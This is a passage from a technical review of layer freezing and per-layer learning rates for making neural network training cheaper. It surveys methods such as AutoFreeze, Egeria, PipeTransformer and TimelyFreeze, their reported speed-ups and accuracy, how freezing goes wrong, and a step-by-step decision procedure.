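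Their formula for predicting the saving assumes that the backward pass takes as much computation as the forward pass. For evenly spaced stopping times, they had to multiply its predictions by 1.3 to match the measured savings. If the backward pass took twice as much computation, the predicted saving would rise by a factor of 4/3. That would explain the correction almost exactly, but not why another of their schedules needed none.

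### Deciding by gradient size

A program can also decide during training. Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, add up each layer's gradients over a fifth of an epoch and compare the size of the total, g, with the one before:

η = |g(previous) − g(current)| / g(previous)

They freeze a layer if every layer below it is frozen and its η is below the median for the layers still training.

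They used this to fine-tune the 12-layer language model BERT, that is, to train the already trained model further on a new task. On several large text collections, a single GPU of the time finished 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast, and average accuracy fell by at most about 0.1 points. Scores fell more on three other tasks, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, for speed-ups of 1.18 to 1.74 times. Freezing a fixed set of layers could lower accuracy far more. On one of those three tasks, freezing up to the ninth layer from the start lowered it from 87.0% to 76.5%.

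Under this rule, a layer that is still moving steadily can look settled. If a layer's total gradient is 10 in every interval, its η is zero and it looks ready to freeze. A layer whose total falls from 1 to 0.5 has an η of 0.5, although it is moving much less. Because the rule uses the median, some layers also always score low enough to freeze, even if none has settled. These faults should matter less in fine-tuning, where the weights are useful from the start.

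Liu and colleagues compared their median rule with an ideal rule that freezes a layer once its SVCCA similarity to the finished network exceeds 0.9. Nobody can use the ideal rule during training, because the finished network doesn't exist yet. On two text collections, the median rule froze layers at about the same times as the ideal one. A lower cut-off froze too few layers, and one that was too high reduced accuracy. Even the ideal rule could freeze a layer too soon, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that small corrections to nearly finished layers can raise accuracy by several points.

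*GradES* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) freezes an individual weight matrix when its gradient changes by less than a set amount from one step to the next. It starts checking only after half of the planned steps. In the fine-tuning experiments, attention matrices stabilised two to three times faster than feed-forward ones, a difference that a rule for whole layers would miss.

The reported speed-ups range from 1.57 to 7.22 times, with accuracy on language tasks up to 1.2% higher. But nothing freezes in the first half of the run, so freezing alone can't make a run more than twice as fast. Speed-ups above two times must include other savings, probably from avoiding the repeated validation tests that ordinary early stopping requires.

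### Comparing layers with a reference copy

*Egeria* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses activations instead of gradients to decide when to freeze layers. During training, the system copies the network, rounds the copy's weights to 8-bit numbers and runs the copy on the CPU while the GPUs continue training. It gives the network and the copy the same batch, measures in each how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of examples, and compares the two sets of similarities. When the difference between the two sets stays nearly constant over several checks, the system freezes the group of layers it is checking and moves on to the group above.

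The copy stands in for the final network, which isn't available yet, but it is only a recent version of the network in training, and the system replaces it regularly. A constant difference between a layer and its copy therefore shows that the layer is changing at a steady rate, which may not be close to zero.

With this method, a ResNet-50 reached its target accuracy on ImageNet 28% faster, a translation transformer 43% faster and BERT 41% faster in fine-tuning. These figures come from GPUs that are now old. When Wang and colleagues adjusted AutoFreeze to save as much time on the ResNet-50, the model lost 1.5 points of accuracy, which suggests that AutoFreeze's gradient rule suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

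They also looked back over the training of a ResNet-56 and estimated that freezing each layer whenever it was stable could have saved 45% of the computation. The system, which has to choose the layers to freeze during training, achieved a speed-up of 23% on that network, perhaps half of what would be possible with hindsight.

*SmartFRZ* (2024) uses a trained predictor to decide which layers to freeze and when, because schedules set by hand don't transfer well between networks and simple rules can't guarantee good accuracy. In a later comparison on a fine-tuned ResNet-50, it halved the computation and lowered accuracy from 82.60% to 81.95%.

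### Putting freed hardware to work

A model too large for one GPU can be split into a pipeline, in which each GPU holds a few neighbouring layers and passes its results to the next. GPUs near the end of the pipeline wait for the first results to arrive, and those near the start wait for the errors to come back. Freezing the lowest layers gives their GPUs less to do, but each training step may still take almost as long.

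He, Li and colleagues (2021) reuse that capacity in *PipeTransformer*. They estimate that a frozen layer needs about a sixth of the memory of a layer in training, because it needs no gradients or stored optimiser values. Once enough layers are frozen, the system packs the model into half as many GPUs and starts a second copy on the others. The copies process different examples and combine their gradients. On a machine with eight GPUs, one pipeline of eight can become two pipelines of four, then four of two, then eight copies on one GPU each. GPUs also spend less time idle in shorter pipelines.

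The system freezes the layers up to the one with the smallest gradient. This is unreliable early in training, because that layer is sometimes near the output, so the system also limits how many layers it can freeze at once. In the main tests, the limit was a third of the layers still training.

On two machines with eight GPUs each, freezing layers and rearranging the GPUs cut the time to fine-tune a vision transformer on ImageNet from 26 hours 30 minutes to 9 hours 21 minutes, with slightly higher accuracy. Skipping computation contributed almost nothing directly to the speedup. Freezing without rearranging the GPUs made training about 5% slower, because the changed pattern of memory use interfered with the software's reuse of memory. The benefit should therefore be greatest when the model has to be split into a long pipeline because memory is short.

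Liu and colleagues reuse freed memory more simply, by giving each GPU more examples at a time. With 11 of BERT's 12 layers frozen, they could finish an epoch in 36 seconds on all 64 GPUs or in 131 seconds on only eight. Using eight cost less than half as much. Using all 64 increased the total batch size ninefold, which can affect what the network learns.

### Storing the outputs of frozen layers

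Frozen layers always give the same output for the same input, so a program can run each training example through them once, save the outputs to disk and train the upper layers on those. This raises the saving in the ten-layer example from 30% to 45%.

Reading from disk also takes time. Liu and colleagues needed about 25 milliseconds to load the stored outputs for a batch and 11 milliseconds to run one layer of BERT, so storing the outputs saved time only when three or more layers were frozen. With a faster GPU, more layers must be frozen before storage saves time, unless the disk is faster too.

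The stored outputs can be much larger than the original data. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* gives the example of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which becomes 256 channels of 56 by 56 numbers after the first residual block of a ResNet-50. That is 5.3 times as many numbers, and each takes four bytes instead of one, so the output needs 21.3 times as much storage as the image. The outputs for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 4 terabytes.

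Data augmentation is a harder problem. Image-training programs usually flip, crop or recolour each picture at random, so the network rarely sees the same version twice, but the stored outputs come from only one version. Wang and colleagues keep the same randomly altered version in every epoch and report no loss of accuracy, but the 2025 study found that training without fresh variation lowered accuracy significantly.

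Flipping the stored output gives a different result from flipping the picture. Suppose a channel responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. In the flipped picture, the same edge is bright on the left, so the channel no longer responds. Flipping the stored output would move the old response to the other side, so the layers above would receive a response to an edge that isn't in the flipped picture. Channels that respond to symmetrical patterns don't have this problem.

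The researchers therefore run both the original and the flipped picture through the frozen layers and compare the outputs channel by channel. They store the complete output for the original, along with the flipped picture's output for the channels that differ most. To train on the flipped picture, the program flips the stored output of the original and replaces those channels with the ones stored from the flipped picture. They apply cropping and noise directly to the stored outputs. For vision transformers, they store and replace the tokens that differ most.

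They froze layers according to FreezeOut's schedule, so the results show what storage adds to ordinary freezing. The middle columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Network and task | All layers trained | FreezeOut | With stored outputs | Computation saved: FreezeOut | Computation saved: stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, from scratch on CIFAR-100 | 74.62 | 73.76 | 73.61 | 19% | 28% |
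| ResNet-50, from scratch on Tiny ImageNet | 64.89 | 64.08 | 63.42 | 28% | 42% |
| ResNet-32, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | 92.91 | 93.06 | 38% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 82.60 | 82.35 | 82.43 | 33% | 49% |
| DeiT vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 89.00 | 88.62 | 88.43 | 33% | 49% |

Fine-tuned networks lost at most 0.6 points, while those trained from scratch lost 1.0 and 1.5. The smaller losses given earlier for training from scratch, 0.15 and 0.66 points, are relative to FreezeOut, not to training all the layers.

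Training was slightly slower overall despite the saved computation. To reduce storage, the researchers compressed the outputs to roughly a tenth of their size, and the computer's main processor had to decompress them before each use. Compressing outputs from more pictures together made training faster but lowered accuracy from about 73.3% to 72.5% with the largest groups, because pictures in the same group always appeared together. The clearest practical gain was in GPU memory, where average use for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fell from 5.0 to 1.7 gigabytes.

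Text usually needs no augmentation, so storing the outputs of frozen layers works better for fine-tuning language models than for training on augmented data. It helps much less in pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, if the model reads most of that text only once, because outputs stored for one passage can't be reused for another.

### Recent systems for language models

*TimelyFreeze* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets how much to freeze based on where freezing would save time. In a pipeline, freezing weights on a GPU that would then sit waiting reduces learning without saving time. The system times each GPU's work with no weights frozen and with all of them frozen, then calculates the least freezing that gives the shortest step. It picks the weights to freeze at random.

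In fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B with one type of pipeline, the system processed 36% more text per second than training without freezing, and its average accuracy on four tests was 54.8%, compared with 54.6%. AutoFreeze was 28% faster than training without freezing and scored 54.0%. Variants of the system increased speed by up to about 40% for this model and 46% for one with 13 billion weights.

Freezing randomly chosen weights worked about as well as freezing weights chosen by how stable their gradients were. In this setting, the benefit seems to come from skipping work at the right moment rather than from finding layers that have settled. The test is an easy one, though, because the model already scored 50.8% before fine-tuning, so freezing could lose only the 3.8 points that fine-tuning added.

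Cho and colleagues also estimate how freezing changes the time needed to reach a given training result. They divide the relative time per step by the average chance that a weight gets updated. In the example above, a step took 73% as long as before, and an average of 64% of the weights were updated. Using 64% as the chance gives a ratio of 1.14, so the frozen run should have needed 14% more time. Yet it did just as well in the same number of steps. The formula may overestimate the time needed for fine-tuning, or the ordinary run may have been longer than necessary. A shorter ordinary run would help decide between these explanations.

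Continued pre-training may call for a different order. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* studies Qwen3 models trained further on new text, and recommends freezing the upper layers and training the lower ones. This saves less computation than freezing the lower layers. In the ten-layer example, freezing the top five layers saves 17%, compared with 33% for the bottom five.

For pre-training from scratch, recent methods tend to delay or slow some layers instead of freezing them. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) multiply each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a number that rises from 0 to 1, more slowly for upper layers. The lower layers can then settle before the upper ones have much influence. They report faster learning and better final performance at several model sizes. Since no layer stops training, the method doesn't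 reduce the compute per step, so any saving comes from needing fewer steps.

### Different learning rates instead of freezing

A layer with a low learning rate can keep adapting, whereas a frozen layer cannot. *Learning Rate Engineering* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that divides the learning rate by 2.6 at each layer down from the top. With three layers and a top rate of 0.01, the middle layer gets 0.0038 and the bottom one 0.0015. With twelve layers, the bottom layer's rate would be about 37,000 times lower than the top layer's. The bottom layer would be almost frozen, but the backward pass would still have to reach it, so the low rate would save no computation.

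Zeng and colleagues analyse a version with one learning rate for the final layer and a lower one for all the layers below it. In one of their theorems, the lower layers' rate shrinks as k^(−3/5), where k is the number of steps, and the final layer's rate shrinks as k^(−2/5). If the two rates start equal, the lower layers' rate is a tenth of the final layer's after 100,000 steps, though it never reaches zero.

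In language models, the best learning rate for a component seems to depend more on what the component does than on which layer it is in. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that the curvature of the loss differs consistently between types of component but not between layers. Setting the learning rate by type made pre-training a model with 1.1 billion weights 1.92 times as fast as well-tuned ordinary training.

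He, Tu and colleagues (2026) later found less benefit in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, which compared several such methods with a single learning rate for the whole model. Earlier methods often did better only when the single rate was badly chosen. At 1 billion weights, setting rates by component type gave a perplexity of 9.77, the same as the best single rate, and in smaller models it did worse.

Their own method, LLR, fits a power law to each weight matrix's spectrum and gives matrices with larger exponents a higher rate:

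rate = η · [1 + 4 · (α − αₘᵢₙ) / (αₘₐₓ − αₘᵢₙ)]

Here η is the base rate and α the exponent, so the rates range from η to 5η. The embedding always gets the highest rate, and the program recalculates the others only during the first 20% of training. These are the resulting perplexities, where lower is better:

| Weights | Single rate | LLR |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 21.94 | 20.30 |
| 135 million | 17.86 | 17.03 |
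| 350 million | 12.96 | 12.71 |
| 1 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 |

The improvement shrank from 7.5% in the smallest model to 1.8% in the largest. Even so, average accuracy on reasoning tests rose by about two points in the models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and training was up to 1.5 times as fast. Raising the rate fivefold for the whole model made it far worse, with a perplexity of 30.56 at 1 billion weights. The gain therefore depends on treating the components differently.

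He and colleagues take a large exponent as a sign that a matrix needs more training. Mason-Williams and colleagues could not use such exponents to distinguish trained layers from reset ones, which casts doubt on this interpretation. The method may work simply because it gives high rates to embeddings and feed-forward parts and low rates to attention. A fixed rule that did the same might provide much of the benefit.

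### How freezing goes wrong

Freezing a layer while the learning rate is high can stop it before it has finished training. Large steps keep weights moving around a good value without reaching it, and the layer can look stable because its average behaviour no longer changes. In the ResNet-56 that Wang and colleagues examined, the lowest group of layers seemed stable from about epoch 50 to epoch 90, then moved again when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Freezing groups of layers at epoch 20 or 50 lowered accuracy by up to nearly two points. A typical sign of freezing too early is that accuracy improves less after the learning rate drops than it does in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues' system unfreezes all layers once the learning rate has fallen tenfold since the first layers froze. FreezeOut addresses the problem by lowering each layer's learning rate before freezing it.

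Freezing layers at the start of training is also risky, because even mild freezing can suppress important early changes. Cho and colleagues therefore freeze nothing until the learning rate reaches its full value.

Batch normalisation in a frozen layer keeps using the statistics of each batch unless it is switched to inference mode. Without the switch, the same image gives different outputs in different batches, which also makes stored outputs wrong. FreezeOut and Egeria both switch batch normalisation to inference mode when they freeze a layer.

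The optimiser can keep moving weights that are supposed to be frozen. If a program freezes a layer by setting its gradient to zero, momentum of 0.9 carries each weight a further nine times the length of its last step. Weight decay continues for as long as training does. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it multiplies each weight by 0.9999 at every step, which leaves 37% of the weight after 10,000 steps. Comparing the frozen weights with a saved copy after a few hundred steps will show whether this is happening, because the two should be identical. MosaicML avoids the problem by removing frozen weights from the optimiser.

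Zeroing gradients also saves no time if the program has already calculated them. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers this way, which was suitable because they wanted to find out which layers needed to change. Freezing can also cause problems when the data or task changes late in training, as the lower layers of their model had to change again in a new training phase. In a long run, a warning sign is that the loss on the new data falls more slowly than in a short unfrozen run from the same checkpoint.

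### A decision procedure

1. Measure the possible saving first. From a saved checkpoint, freeze the lowest half of the layers and time a few hundred steps. If the steps are hardly faster, freezing isn't worth pursuing on that hardware.
2. Train an ordinary network for the shorter time that freezing would take, with a learning rate that finishes falling by the end. Freezing has to beat this network.
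3. When training from scratch, leave every layer trainable until the learning rate has finished rising and at least 10% of the run is over. Then freeze only the lowest layers, preferably after lowering their learning rate. In fine-tuning, freezing can start sooner and go further.
4. Freeze from the bottom up without gaps, unless the aim is to protect upper layers during further training on new text.
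5. Turn off gradient calculation for the frozen layers, remove their weights from the optimiser and fix their batch normalisation. Then check that the weights really stay the same.
6. Store outputs only if the same examples will come round again without new random changes, and if loading an output is faster than recalculating it.
7. Unfreeze the layers when the learning rate falls sharply or the data changes. If accuracy on validation examples still falls behind that of the shorter ordinary run, stop freezing, and consider a lower learning rate for those layers instead.
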